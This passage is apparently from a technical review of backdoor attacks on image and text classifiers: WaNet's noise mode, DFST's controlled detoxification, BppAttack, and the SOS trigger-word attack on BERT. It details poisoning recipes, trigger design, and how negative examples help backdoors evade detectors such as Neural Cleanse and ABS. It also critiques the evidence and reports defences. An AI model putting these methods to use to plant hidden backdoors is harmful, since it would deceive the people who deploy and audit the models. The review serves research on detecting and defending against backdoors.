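With $\rho_a = 0.1$ and $\rho_n = 0.2$, an epoch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 contains about 35,000 clean images, 5,000 images warped by $M$ and labeled "airplane", and 10,000 images with the noisy warp and their true labels. About 500 of the attack images and 1,000 of the noise images show airplanes, so they do little to train the gate. That leaves roughly 4,500 examples on which the backdoor should fire and 9,000 on which it should not.

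The two-to-one ratio penalises a gate that reacts to warping in general. If the network can detect that a picture of a frog is warped but can't tell $M$ from its noisy version, the labels conflict, as they did in the input-aware attack without its diversity loss. The best it can do is give "airplane" a probability of one third, so the backdoor never fires. To lower the loss further, it has to distinguish the two kinds of warp.

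Noise images also replace clean ones in the training set. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which tests a defence at unusually high poison rates, reports that WaNet's clean accuracy dropped once attack images exceeded 30% of the set. When attack images make up 50% of the set, noise images take up another 20%, leaving only 30% clean.

The warp $M$ is determined by 32 random numbers, but the noise gives every pixel its own random offset, which takes 2,048 independent numbers for a 32 by 32 image. These offsets average zero, so over any neighbourhood of pixels the noisy field still moves the picture roughly as $M$ does. A negative example therefore contains both the trigger and noise, much like the LOTUS images that carry the right patch together with a wrong one. A network that responded only to the broad shape of the distortion would treat both kinds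 of image as triggered. To fit the training data, the gate has to respond to both the warp and the absence of noise.

A single threshold on the amount of distortion won't work either. The average size of the displacements is zero on a clean image and about 0.5 under $M$. Under the noisy field it is about 0.67, if $M$ and the added noise are both roughly uniform between $-1$ and 1. The toy gate has a single threshold, so if it fired on $M$, it would also fire on the noisy images. WaNet's gate has to fire in the middle of the range and switch off above it, or use a different feature.

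In their conference slides, Nguyen and Tran write that noise mode is meant to "guarantee the uniqueness of warping field". The training rule is narrower than that, because no training image combines a different smooth field with the image's true label. The data therefore don't determine how the network should respond to such a field.

### Accuracy

Nguyen and Tran tested the attack on four datasets, including CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They sorted these faces into eight classes by whether the person had heavy make-up, an open mouth and a smile. Noise accuracy is the share of images classified correctly under the noisy warp. The table gives results for a single target class and for the all-to-all version.

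| Dataset | One target: clean | Attack | Noise | All-to-all: clean | Attack | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% | 99.44% | 95.90% | 94.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% | 94.43% | 93.36% | 91.47% |
| GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% | 99.39% | 98.31% | 98.96% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% | 78.73% | 78.58% | 76.12% |

With one target class, the noisy warp lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points, while mismatched triggers in the input-aware attack lowered it by about 6.5 points. These drops don't show how much more precisely WaNet distinguishes its trigger from near-copies, because detecting jitter is probably easier than deciding whether a trigger belongs to the image it is on.

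Clean accuracy is roughly the ceiling for all-to-all attack accuracy, because the network has to recognise the true class before it can name the next one. CelebA's attack accuracy of 78.58% is therefore almost as high as it could be. MNIST shows a larger loss, with 95.90% attack accuracy against 99.44% clean accuracy.

The attack doesn't depend on a particular random choice of warping field. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different field, and got a clean accuracy of 94.42 ± 0.08%, an attack accuracy of 99.40 ± 0.21% and a noise accuracy of 93.16 ± 0.43%. Noise accuracy varied most and averaged about 1.3 points below clean accuracy, twice the gap for the model in the table. They did not report how each model responds to images warped with another model's field, which would directly test the trigger's uniqueness.

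*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied the same 70/10/20 split to CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, after adapting it to a task by prompt tuning (learning the prompt rather than retraining the whole model). On nine datasets, attack success averaged 92% for classes seen in training and 81% for held-out classes. The worst case was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where success fell from 86.79% to 44.36%. A gate that detected only the warp should work on any class, so the gate here probably depended partly on image content.

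### What the ablation supports

WaNet passed the three defences from the earlier sections. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices below 2 on all four datasets, STRIP's blending destroyed the warp, and Fine-Pruning never lowered attack accuracy much below clean accuracy. Detectors have since improved, and *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports detection rates of 96% to 98% for WaNet at a 10% poison rate. Nguyen and Tran say WaNet passed Neural Cleanse because its trigger is a warp and the defence searches for a patch, but their ablation shows that this explanation is incomplete.

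Models trained without noise mode had about the same clean and attack accuracy, but they failed the Neural Cleanse test. For the class "airplane" on CIFAR-10, the search returned a large pattern shaped roughly like an airplane on an honest model, but a much smaller pattern of scattered points on the model trained without noise mode. Adding noise mode brought the pattern back close to the honest model's. The same change appeared on MNIST and GTSRB, and again on all three datasets with a different target class. The WaNet paper omits CelebA, where even the honest model's patterns were too sparse to interpret. It infers from the scattered points that the network had "cheated" by learning pixel-level artefacts of the warp rather than the warp itself.

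VinAI Research warns in its *WaNet* code release that Neural Cleanse is unstable and that its index can change from run to run, so a single index just above or below 2 would be weak evidence. Six pairs of patterns that change in the same way across datasets and targets are much better evidence.

The experiment doesn't fully support the inference about artefacts. Interpolation does leave traces, and because $M$ is fixed, it blurs the same places in every image. Without noise mode, a network could detect this blur and ignore the geometry. But Neural Cleanse can only return an overlay, and it returns the smallest one that pushes images into the target class. The scattered points show that such a shortcut existed, but not that the network used it to recognise warped images.

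Nguyen and Tran do not report the noise accuracy of the WaNet model trained without noise mode, though they gave the equivalent figure for the input-aware attack, where cross-trigger accuracy fell to about 10%. If almost any warp activated the backdoor in the WaNet model trained without noise mode, that would support their reading. It would also have helped to blur clean images as interpolation does, without moving anything, and see whether this activates the backdoor.

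Noise mode could also have removed the scattered-point patterns without changing how the network recognises the warp. The noise images have small irregular changes at every pixel and keep their true labels, so they train the network to ignore scattered disturbances. Neural Cleanse would then find no small pattern, even if the gate still relied on interpolation traces.

The contrast between artefact and warp is also less clear than it sounds, because a network never receives the original image and can detect a half-pixel displacement only through its effect on the pixels. It is more useful to distinguish a gate that responds to local traces wherever they occur from one that responds to their arrangement over the whole image. Noise mode discourages the first kind of gate, because noise images are full of local traces. It also requires the network to detect jitter, which is itself a pixel-level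 feature.

### Noise mode on larger images

An independent team had to drop noise mode to make WaNet work on larger images. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) tested the attack on 30 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a width of 224 pixels. Because WaNet changes only the training data and not the loss, schedule or architecture, the team ran it as a data-only attack, although Nguyen and Tran had assumed full control of training.

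With noise mode off and the strength doubled to 1, the four-by-four control grid gave an attack success rate of only 6.87%. Attack success rose as the grid became finer:

| Control grid ($k$), noise mode off | 4 | 32 | 128 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 6.87% | 14.98% | 91.69% | 96.22% |

At $k = 224$ every pixel has its own control point, so the field is entirely jitter rather than a smooth warp. This fits the artefact reading, since the network learned the trigger only when it left strong traces from pixel to pixel. But the smooth warp may instead have been too faint to learn, because it was weaker relative to the picture. A displacement of one pixel is 0.4% of a width of 224, while half a pixel is 1.6% of a width of 32.

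Turning noise mode on at $k = 224$ cut attack success from 96.22% to 31.72% and clean accuracy from 80.98% to 79.37%. The roughness of the trigger may explain the loss. On CIFAR-10, the positive examples are smooth and the negative ones are rough, so the network can separate them by texture. When the trigger itself is rough, adding noise produces another rough field of almost the same size, and the gate would have to recognise the particular displacements at particular pixels. Noise mode therefore does little harm only when the near-triggers differ from the trigger in some easily visible way.

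*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found a similar drawback in a simpler model. It added parts of a pixel trigger to MNIST images without changing their labels. Both the partial triggers and the complete trigger lost much of their power. This is expected in a linear model, where each pixel contributes a fixed amount to the output, so weakening parts of the trigger also weakens the complete trigger.

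Noise mode doesn't seem to slow backdoor learning much on small images. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained WaNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the network learned the backdoor within about ten epochs, well before it had finished learning to classify clean images.

### Photographs of a screen

Nguyen and Tran also tested whether the attack still works on photographs of warped images. They displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly, and the attack succeeded on 48 of the 50 triggered ones (96%). With so few images, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

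WaNet's backdoor may still work on a photograph of a screen, even though the photograph changes every pixel and the backdoor switches off when pixels move by half a pixel at random. The input-aware attack survived smoothing because no negative example looked like the damage, and the same is true here. The noise images have independent jitter at each pixel, while a camera mostly adds smooth changes, such as a slight tilt, blur or a shift in colour. The positive examples may have included some of these changes, since Nguyen and Tran trained with random crops, rotations and flips. If they applied these after the warp, the network learned to respond to shifted and tilted versions of the trigger.

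The photographs do not show whether the gate uses the warp's geometry or its pixel traces. A picture 32 pixels wide must be enlarged on a screen to be visible, so the camera probably recorded each original pixel as a block, and traces at that scale could survive when the photograph is reduced again. A recapture test on the model without noise mode would show whether noise mode affects the tolerance to recapture, but the paper does not report one.

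The warp doesn't survive every kind of resampling. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* tested ShrinkPad, a defence that shrinks an image by 10% and pads it back to its original size, on 30 classes of faces from VGGFace2. WaNet's attack success fell from 98.75% to 30.13%, while a patch trigger's fell only from 88.14% to 61.50%. The WaNet model's clean accuracy also dropped, from 91.41% to 78.62%. The face images were 224 pixels wide, like the ImageNet photographs for which the team had switched to a rough field without noise mode. If they used the same settings for the faces, the result shows that a pixel-scale trigger is fragile but is little evidence about the smooth one.

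### Inside the network

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet with a defence called spectral signatures, which looks for poisoned training images that stand out in the network's internal representation. With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 1,172 warped ones, the two groups overlapped completely. From this and the pruning results, Nguyen and Tran suggested that WaNet lacks the small group of neurons that usually dominates a backdoor.

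Later work suggests the opposite. *BAN* (2024) learns a mask that divides the 8,192 values in a network's last feature layer into a benign part and a backdoor part. In a WaNet model, the mask gave the backdoor part only about a tenth of the total weight, and classifying images from that part alone gave a high loss of 2.34. In a BadNets model, the backdoor part got nearly three quarters of the weight, but the loss was only 0.26, so most of that part was ordinary information about the image. *BAN* concludes that backdoor features are more prominent in WaNet and the input-aware attack than in the patch attack. Similarly, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that 12 attacks designed to hide in the input or in the features still produce prominent backdoor neurons that a defender can find in the weights.

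The comparison in *BAN* can't isolate the effect of noise mode, because WaNet differs from a patch attack in both its trigger and its negative examples. Noise mode may still contribute, since a gate that must reject near-copies of its trigger may need dedicated features.

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked at where the gate forms in models that process an image as a sequence of square patches. For each layer, they subtracted the activations of clean images from those of their triggered copies and averaged the differences into one vector. Removing the direction of one such vector from the weights cut average attack success over 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. For WaNet and some other attacks, the success rate fell below 5%. A gate that rejects near-copies of its trigger can therefore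 still depend on one direction, which a defender who knows the trigger can remove.

For patches, adding the vector to clean images triggered the backdoor from the earliest layers onward. For WaNet and the input-aware attack, adding a fixed vector in the early layers triggered the backdoor less often than the attack itself does. The same warp changes different pixels in different images, so early layers may hold only image-specific traces, which later layers combine into a common signal. That would be evidence against a gate that looks for fixed values at fixed pixels.

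The models came from BackdoorBench, a public library whose documentation for *attack.Wanet* lists a setting for the share of "cross" samples in each batch, so they were probably trained on some noise images. Karayalçin and colleagues did not vary that share, so their layer results could come from the warp, from noise mode or from both. When they fine-tuned two other transformer designs themselves, the patch attack reached a high success rate after 5 epochs and WaNet after 20.

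## Negative examples found by searching the model itself: the deep feature space attack

Cross-trigger mode and noise mode both require the attacker to guess in advance which imitations of the trigger the network will wrongly accept. No negative example covers a shortcut that the attacker didn't foresee. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) searched the partly trained model for its shortcuts. They trained a backdoor, looked for simple image changes that set it off, added images with those changes to the training set under their true labels, and trained again. They call this procedure controlled detoxification. The whole attack, which they call DFST for deep feature space trojan, requires the attacker to control training.

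### A sunset as the trigger

The trigger is a visual style. A translator network repaints any picture to look as if it was taken at sunset, and the backdoored classifier should give every repainted picture the attacker's label. Cheng and colleagues trained the translator on 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the classifier's training images. They used CycleGAN, which learns to convert between two collections of images without matched pairs. CycleGAN trains one translator in each direction, together with networks that learn to distinguish translated images from genuine ones. A further loss penalises any difference between the original picture and the result of converting it to the sunset style and back, which stops the translator from replacing the picture with an unrelated sunset.

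Repainting changes the images enough that clean CIFAR-10 classifiers recognised only 55% to 61% of them, compared with more than 91% of the originals.

A sunset style alters colour, contrast and texture together, but a network needs only one of these to fit the poisoned labels. In one example the network learned a purplish tint, and adding that tint to a clean image with a plain colour filter also set off the backdoor. A detector called ABS found this shortcut. ABS raises the activation of one neuron at a time on clean images and checks whether the prediction changes. For neurons that change it, ABS searches for a small patch or simple filter that excites them, and it flags the model if that patch or filter causes misclassification.

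### The loop

The first step is ordinary poisoning. On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues repainted 100 images per class (2% of the training set), gave them the target label, and trained the network until clean accuracy and attack success were both high.

They then looked for the neurons that carry the backdoor. For each neuron they compared its activation $a$ on a clean image with its activation $a'$ on the repainted copy. They counted the neuron as compromised if the rise $\delta = a' - a$ met two conditions,

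$$\delta > \lambda\, a_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad \delta > \gamma\, a,$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the largest activation in the layer on clean images. Suppose $a_{\max} = 10$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. A neuron that goes from 0.01 to 0.05 grows fivefold but fails the first condition, because the rise is trivial for that layer. A neuron that goes from 8 to 9.5 fails the second, because it was already very active. A neuron that goes from 1 to 4 passes both. In convolutional layers, Cheng and colleagues treated each channel as one neuron and summed its values over the image.

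Next they trained a small image-to-image network, the feature injector $G$, to excite a compromised neuron $n$. With $x' = G(x)$ and $p_t$ for the probability of the target class, the injector minimises

$$-w_1\, a_n(x') + w_2 \sum_{m \neq n} |a_m(x') - a_m(x)| - w_3\, \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x') - w_4 \log p_t(x').$$

The first term raises the chosen neuron's activation, and the second keeps the other neurons in the layer where they were. SSIM is a score of how similar two images look to a person, so the third term limits the visible change. The last term rewards changes that actually produce the target label. (The printed algorithm leaves out the absolute value, which would reward pushing the other neurons down, while the text asks for them to stay the same.)

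The negative examples are the injector's outputs on clean images. On CIFAR-10, each round added 50 per class, or 1% of the training set in total, with their true labels. Cheng and colleagues then retrained the classifier on the enlarged set and repeated the process, since the new model may have picked up another shortcut. The loop ends when the injector can no longer reach a low loss or the computing budget runs out. Their examples cover three rounds, in which the injected changes went from colour filters to more complex and less visible changes.

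### Searching compared with choosing in advance

In the toy gate, a search can raise the threshold without the attacker having to decide how much of the patch to mask. The first threshold was 18 of the patch's 36 pixels, so an imitation with 19 pixels activated the gate. If the attacker finds this weakest working imitation, labels it "off" and refits the widest-margin threshold, the threshold moves to 27.5 pixels. The weakest working imitation now has 28 pixels, and labelling it "off" moves the threshold to 32. A third round finds an imitation with 33 pixels and moves the threshold to 34.5, so a patch missing two pixels no longer works.

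Unlike this search, which looks for borderline cases, the feature injector looks for changes that excite the neuron strongly, and the strongest may be the sunset style itself. If the injector reproduced that style, the negative examples would contradict the poisoned ones, as they did in the input-aware attack without its diversity loss. The backdoor would then stop firing, because three rounds on CIFAR-10 produce 1,500 negative examples, against 1,000 repainted images with the target label.

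Cheng and colleagues made the injector slightly simpler than the translator, which probably prevents this. But it also means the loop cannot remove a shortcut that is too complex for the injector, even if that shortcut is simpler than the full style. They say an attacker can adjust the strength of the attack by changing the complexity of either network, but they report no experiment that does so.

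The search also needs the model's internal activations and repeated retraining, so a data-only attacker cannot run it on the victim's model. Such an attacker could search a model of their own and publish the resulting images, but the victim's network might learn different shortcuts.

### Results before and after detoxification

Cheng and colleagues tested nine classifiers. They report clean accuracy and attack success after detoxification for the six trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The last column shows the number of neurons from which ABS recovered a working trigger before detoxification. After detoxification, ABS found no such neurons in any model.

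| Model | Clean accuracy: original | Poisoned | Detoxified | Attack success: poisoned | Detoxified | ABS neurons before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 91.4% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 92.5% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 98.5% | 97.6% | 2 |
| GTSRB, NiN | 96.3% | 96.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 3 |
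| GTSRB, VGG | 97.3% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet32 | 96.7% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 98.0% | none |

Detoxification lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points and changed attack success by less than 2 points either way. It's hard to know how much of these changes is noise. Cheng and colleagues describe a test on 200 images per classifier, but a rate of 99.9% is impossible with 200 images.

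Of the other three models, two classified faces (VGG-Face) and one classified ten classes of ImageNet. Poisoning alone gave attack success rates of 85.2% and 92.0% on the face models and 99.0% on the ImageNet model. ABS missed all three even before detoxification. Across all nine models, it flagged five before detoxification and none after.

Training the CycleGAN took about 5 hours on one consumer graphics card, poisoning took 15 to 90 minutes, and detoxification took 1 to 2.5 hours. The whole attack therefore takes about six to nine hours per model, or less if the attacker reuses the CycleGAN for several models.

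The results from the other two detectors provide little evidence about the effect of detoxification. Neural Cleanse missed all nine models, giving each an index between 1.3 and 1.9, below its threshold of 2, but Cheng and colleagues don't report its results before detoxification. They attribute the failure to the trigger covering the whole image, which it already did before detoxification. Universal Litmus Patterns, a detector that learns from examples of clean and backdoored models, missed the face and ImageNet models. Its training set contained no DFST models because making enough of them would have required too many resources.

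### A deeper feature or a weaker detector

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the detoxified network relies on deep features instead of simple ones. Their definition of a feature space attack doesn't support this, because it requires only that the difference between an image and its triggered copy vary from image to image. Even an opaque patch meets that requirement, since the difference depends on the pixels it covers.

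Their direct evidence comes from a VGG network trained on GTSRB. After every round, they counted the compromised neurons in each layer and how many of those they could use to train a successful injector. Both counts fell, the second faster, and the decline was greatest in the early layers. They infer that the remaining neurons work together to represent more complex features, so exciting any one of them no longer reproduces the trigger.

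The counts also fit a less interesting explanation, that the network keeps a simple feature but spreads it across more neurons. In the earlier example, a neuron counted as compromised if its rise was more than 1. If one neuron's rise of 3 becomes a rise of 0.3 in each of ten neurons, the next layer can receive the same total signal, but the test flags none of the ten. The loop encourages this spreading because its negative examples come from neurons the test flagged.

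ABS likewise starts from single neurons and then looks for a simple change that excites them. The loop therefore trains the model against a search much like the one ABS runs, so the model's success against ABS is weak evidence that it would evade other searches. Simple triggers can evade ABS too. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) ran ABS on 30 clean and 30 backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack. ABS missed 24 of the 30 DFST models and 29 of the 30 models with SIG, which blends one fixed pattern into every image. ABS isn't reliable on patches either. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026), it detected 7 of 10 patch backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean models.

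BEAGLE also found that ABS can recover the DFST backdoor if its search is restricted to changes similar to those the trigger makes. BEAGLE infers these changes from a few triggered images from other models with the same type of attack. The search treats the trigger as a local filter, in which each new pixel is a weighted sum of the 3 by 3 block around the old one, plus a constant. With this restriction, ABS found 25 of the 30 DFST models and flagged no clean ones. The recovered filters worked on 96% of images on average, up from 53%.

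A filter that covers only three pixels across cannot represent a scene, so much of the backdoor apparently still responds to local changes in colour and brightness. The filter is still flexible, because its weights can differ at every pixel, which gives 30,720 adjustable numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. The same search reached an average success rate of 79% on clean models, so some of the recovered triggers' power has nothing to do with the backdoor. The four researchers behind DFST also worked on BEAGLE, so this isn't an independent test, but it counts against their own earlier claim.

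A more direct test would apply new colour filters and other styles to clean images and measure the false trigger rate before and after detoxification. Cheng and colleagues do not report such a test. They did alter the brightness, saturation and contrast of repainted GTSRB images by 20%, and attack success stayed at 97% or above. The backdoor still works on altered copies of its real trigger, as the input-aware and WaNet backdoors did, because none of the negative examples is an altered version of the sunset style.

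### Adversarial training with one exception

Adversarial training protects a classifier against small input changes that cause errors. At each step it searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss, within a size limit $\epsilon$, and trains on the changed image with its true label:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y).$$

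Controlled detoxification has the same structure. The injector searches for changes that fool the current model, and retraining attaches the true labels. Written in the same form, with $T$ for the sunset translator and sums over the relevant images, its training loss is

$$\sum \ell(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \sum \ell(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y_t) + \sum \ell(f_\theta(G(x)),\, y).$$

The middle term reverses the aim of adversarial training, which is to leave no change that fools the model. The attacker wants exactly one such change to work, and keeps training the model on it while removing the others. Adversarial training also usually finds a separate change for each image, under a strict limit per pixel, and repeats the search throughout training. The injector instead learns one transformation for many images, limited by its own architecture and the similarity score.

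A defender can use the same kind of example against the backdoor. MOTH, for instance, trains on images with recovered triggers, labeled with their true classes. BEAGLE's removal test did this with its reconstructed triggers and 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, which cut DFST's attack success from 99.6% to 14.2% and clean accuracy from 88.9% to 87.6%. The backdoor can weaken because the defender leaves out the middle term. The same treatment reduced a patch backdoor's success to 1.3%, so DFST was harder to remove. But an attack that imitates reflections in glass was about as hard to remove (13.6%), even though it uses no detoxification.

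Ordinary adversarial training didn't remove the DFST backdoor. Cheng and colleagues retrained the six detoxified models on clean images with small adversarial changes, using two standard methods. Attack success fell by at most 3.3 points, while one of the methods cut a simple colour-filter backdoor from about 99% to between 42% and 44% on GTSRB. Detoxification may not be why the DFST backdoor survived, since a plain patch backdoor survived just as well and the experiment included no DFST models from before detoxification. The likelier reason is that a sunset changes an image far more than the small perturbations in adversarial training do, so the defender's search never reaches it.

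*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) uses adversarial training as part of a backdoor attack. Its trigger reduces the colour depth of an image from 8 bits to 5, so each pixel value moves to the nearest of 32 levels. Rounding alone changes a value by at most about 4 out of 255. The attack also spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide bands of colour. To make negative examples, it searches the current model for small changes that push an image into the target class. A contrastive loss then trains the network to keep these images apart from triggered ones.

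On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate was 99.91% and clean accuracy was 94.54%, compared with 94.88% for an honest model. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in the model trained without the negative examples but missed it in the one trained with them. Wang, Zhai and Ma say that the negative examples make the learned trigger more precise, but they tested this only with Neural Cleanse. Their search looks for any small change to an image that makes the network predict the target class, whether or not the change resembles reduced colour depth. As with WaNet's noise mode, training the network to ignore those changes could defeat Neural Cleanse without affecting how the network responds to imitations of the real trigger.

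## Partial text triggers kept at their true labels: SOS and composite prompts

The deep feature space attack has to search for near-triggers because a visual style has no obvious parts. A text trigger consists of words, so an attacker can list many of its near-triggers in advance by leaving some words out. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) used a whole sentence as the trigger. The attacker inserts a neutral remark, such as "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", into some of the training reviews and gives them the attacker's label. The experiments poisoned 0.5% to 5% of the training set.

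A sentence used as a trigger is harder to detect by perplexity than a single rare word such as "cf". Perplexity is high when a text is improbable under a language model, so deleting a word that doesn't belong lowers it sharply. A defender can delete each word of a text in turn and look for such a drop. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, found that this test flagged the rare word in at least 98% of triggered reviews on three datasets, and the sentence in at most 0.04%. But the parts of the sentence are ordinary phrases, so people who used them in their own reviews would also set off the backdoor, notice the wrong result and expose it.

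### Fragments of a trigger sentence

Yang and colleagues trained BERT to classify IMDB film reviews, with the cinema sentence as the trigger. They inserted the sentence, or a shorter one made from its words, into test reviews from outside the target class. The table gives the share of these reviews that each model assigned to the target class.

| Inserted text | Words | Honest model | Backdoored model |
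|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger sentence | 14 | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| I have watched this movie with my friends | 8 | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| I have watched this movie last weekend | 7 | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 9 | 5.77% | 39.59% |
| My friends have watched this movie last weekend | 8 | not reported | 80.31% |
| My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 10 | not reported | 12.31% |

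Yang and colleagues explain the misfires with BERT's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the vector that the classifier uses. In the backdoored model, the last layer's weights concentrated on the trigger sentence, and their sum was still large when only part of the sentence was present. Yang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor fires once enough of the trigger's words appear.

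That is the toy gate's rule, but it doesn't fit the table well. The longest fragment fired least, and a fragment half as long as the trigger fired almost as often as the whole sentence. The network seems to have relied on a few of the words. Results were similar on Amazon product reviews, where the trigger was "I have bought it from a store with my friends last weekend". The two fragments that ended in "last weekend" fired more than 99% of the time, and the two that ended in "from a store" fired 24.80% and 6.77% of the time.

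### The false trigger rate

To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues defined a false trigger rate for text. For a fragment $S$, a classifier $f$ and a target class $y_t$, it is

$$\mathrm{FTR}(S) = \frac{\text{number of texts with } y \neq y_t \text{ and } f(x+S) = y_t}{\text{number of texts with } y \neq y_t},$$

where $x+S$ is the text $x$ with the fragment inserted. The rate for a complete trigger is the average over all of its fragments that people might plausibly write. In practice, Yang and colleagues averaged over five fragments that they picked by hand. On IMDB they also tried three, seven and nine, and the average for the sentence trigger was 75.55%, 66.01% and 64.43%, compared with 63.85% for five.

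They inserted the fragments because few test reviews contain any given phrase, and those that contain one phrase differ from those that contain another. Inserting every fragment into the same texts makes the rates comparable.

The sentence trigger's false trigger rate was between 55% and 72% on three sets of reviews. On two sets of online comments, where the classifier detects toxic language, it was 88% and 99%. Rare-word triggers have no false trigger rate because a single word can't be split into partial triggers.

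### SOS: leaving out one word

The attack that Yang and colleagues propose, SOS, fires only when all of a small set of trigger words appear in the text. For IMDB the words are "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". The attacker first trains an honest classifier on clean data, then builds two sets of altered texts. With $T$ for the set of trigger words and $x \oplus W$ for the text $x$ with the words in $W$ inserted at random positions, they are

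$$D_p = \{(x \oplus T,\; y_t) : y \neq y_t\}, \qquad D_n = \{(x \oplus (T \setminus w),\; y) : w \in T\}.$$

The first set contains texts from outside the target class, with every trigger word inserted and the label changed to the attacker's. The second contains the negative examples, which have all the trigger words except one, $w$, and keep their true labels.

Yang and colleagues sampled 10% of each class for each kind of altered text. IMDB has about 23,000 training reviews, so if the two classes are equally large, there are about 1,150 poisoned reviews. With three ways to leave out a trigger word and two classes to draw from, there are about 6,900 negative examples, six for every poisoned one.

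If the attacker drew the negative examples only from the non-target class, here negative reviews, every training text with exactly two trigger words would be labelled "negative". The network could then lower its loss by treating two trigger words as a sign of a negative review. A favourable review that mentioned friends and a weekend might be classified as negative, a second backdoor with the opposite effect. If the attacker drew them only from the target class, two trigger words would predict the target label and the misfires would get worse. When both classes supply equal numbers, two trigger words don't predict the label, so the network has to use the rest of the review. Yang and colleagues give this reason in one sentence and do not report what happens when one class is missing.

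The toy gate shows why negative examples only need to leave out one word at a time. Suppose the gate counts how many of the three words are present. Without negative examples, the training data have counts of 0 and 3, so the widest-margin threshold is 1.5 and two words fire the backdoor. Negative examples with a count of 2 move the threshold to 2.5, so neither one nor two words fire it. The margin again shrinks, from 1.5 to 0.5.

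Single words needed no negative examples of their own. Three of the five IMDB fragments contain one trigger word, and they activated the backdoor 10.60%, 6.31% and 7.44% of the time. The two that contain a pair of trigger words activated it 8.10% and 9.29% of the time.

### Changing only the trigger words' embeddings

In the second stage, SOS trains on these two sets but updates only the embeddings of the trigger words, which are the lists of numbers that represent those words at the network's input. Each embedding has 768 entries in the base version of BERT, so with three trigger words the attacker adjusts 2,304 of the network's roughly 110 million parameters. Yang and colleagues limited the updates this way so that the backdoor would depend on whether the words appear and not on the random positions where training inserted them.

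The restriction also protects clean accuracy. A text that contains none of the trigger words passes through the same network as before, so its classification can't change. Only texts with at least one of these words could be classified differently, and the negative examples train the network to keep classifying those correctly. The attacker therefore needs no unmodified clean examples in the second stage.

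Each table cell gives the figure for the sentence trigger, then the one for SOS with three words. Both attacks used the same trigger sentences at test time. For the two comment datasets, Twitter and Jigsaw, the accuracy columns give macro F1, the average across classes of a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Dataset | Accuracy of honest model | Accuracy | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
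|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.46% | 93.41% / 93.49% | 95.97% / 95.66% | 63.85% / 8.35% |
| Amazon | 97.03% | 97.04% / 97.03% | 99.50% / 99.98% | 55.23% / 4.11% |
| Yelp | 97.39% | 97.41% / 97.34% | 98.54% / 97.18% | 72.02% / 5.50% |
| Twitter | 93.89% | 93.94% / 93.89% | 99.98% / 99.97% | 88.00% / 8.89% |
| Jigsaw | 80.79% | 81.02% / 80.81% | 99.49% / 98.50% | 99.23% / 10.27% |

SOS lowered the false trigger rate by a factor of at least seven and reduced attack success by at most 1.4 points. A version with four trigger words gave similar results.

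The backdoor was less durable, however. Yang and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the poisoned classifier and fine-tunes it on clean data from a related task. After poisoning on Yelp and fine-tuning on IMDB, the SOS attack succeeded only 40.21% of the time, against 96.01% for the sentence trigger. SOS succeeded 94.23% of the time when they poisoned the model on Amazon reviews instead, which include more film reviews, and 99.94% when they poisoned on Jigsaw and fine-tuned on Twitter. They suggest that a large model memorises a fixed sentence more easily than a set of independent words.

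The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the negative examples, because SOS also changes the trigger from a sentence to a set of words and freezes most of the network. An earlier attack better isolates their effect. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted a backdoor that fires only when two chosen words appear together. When they trained only on sentences with both words, either word alone triggered the backdoor with high probability. For every poisoned sentence, they then added two negative examples, each containing only one of the words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this idea is similar to theirs.

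### Problems with the false trigger rate

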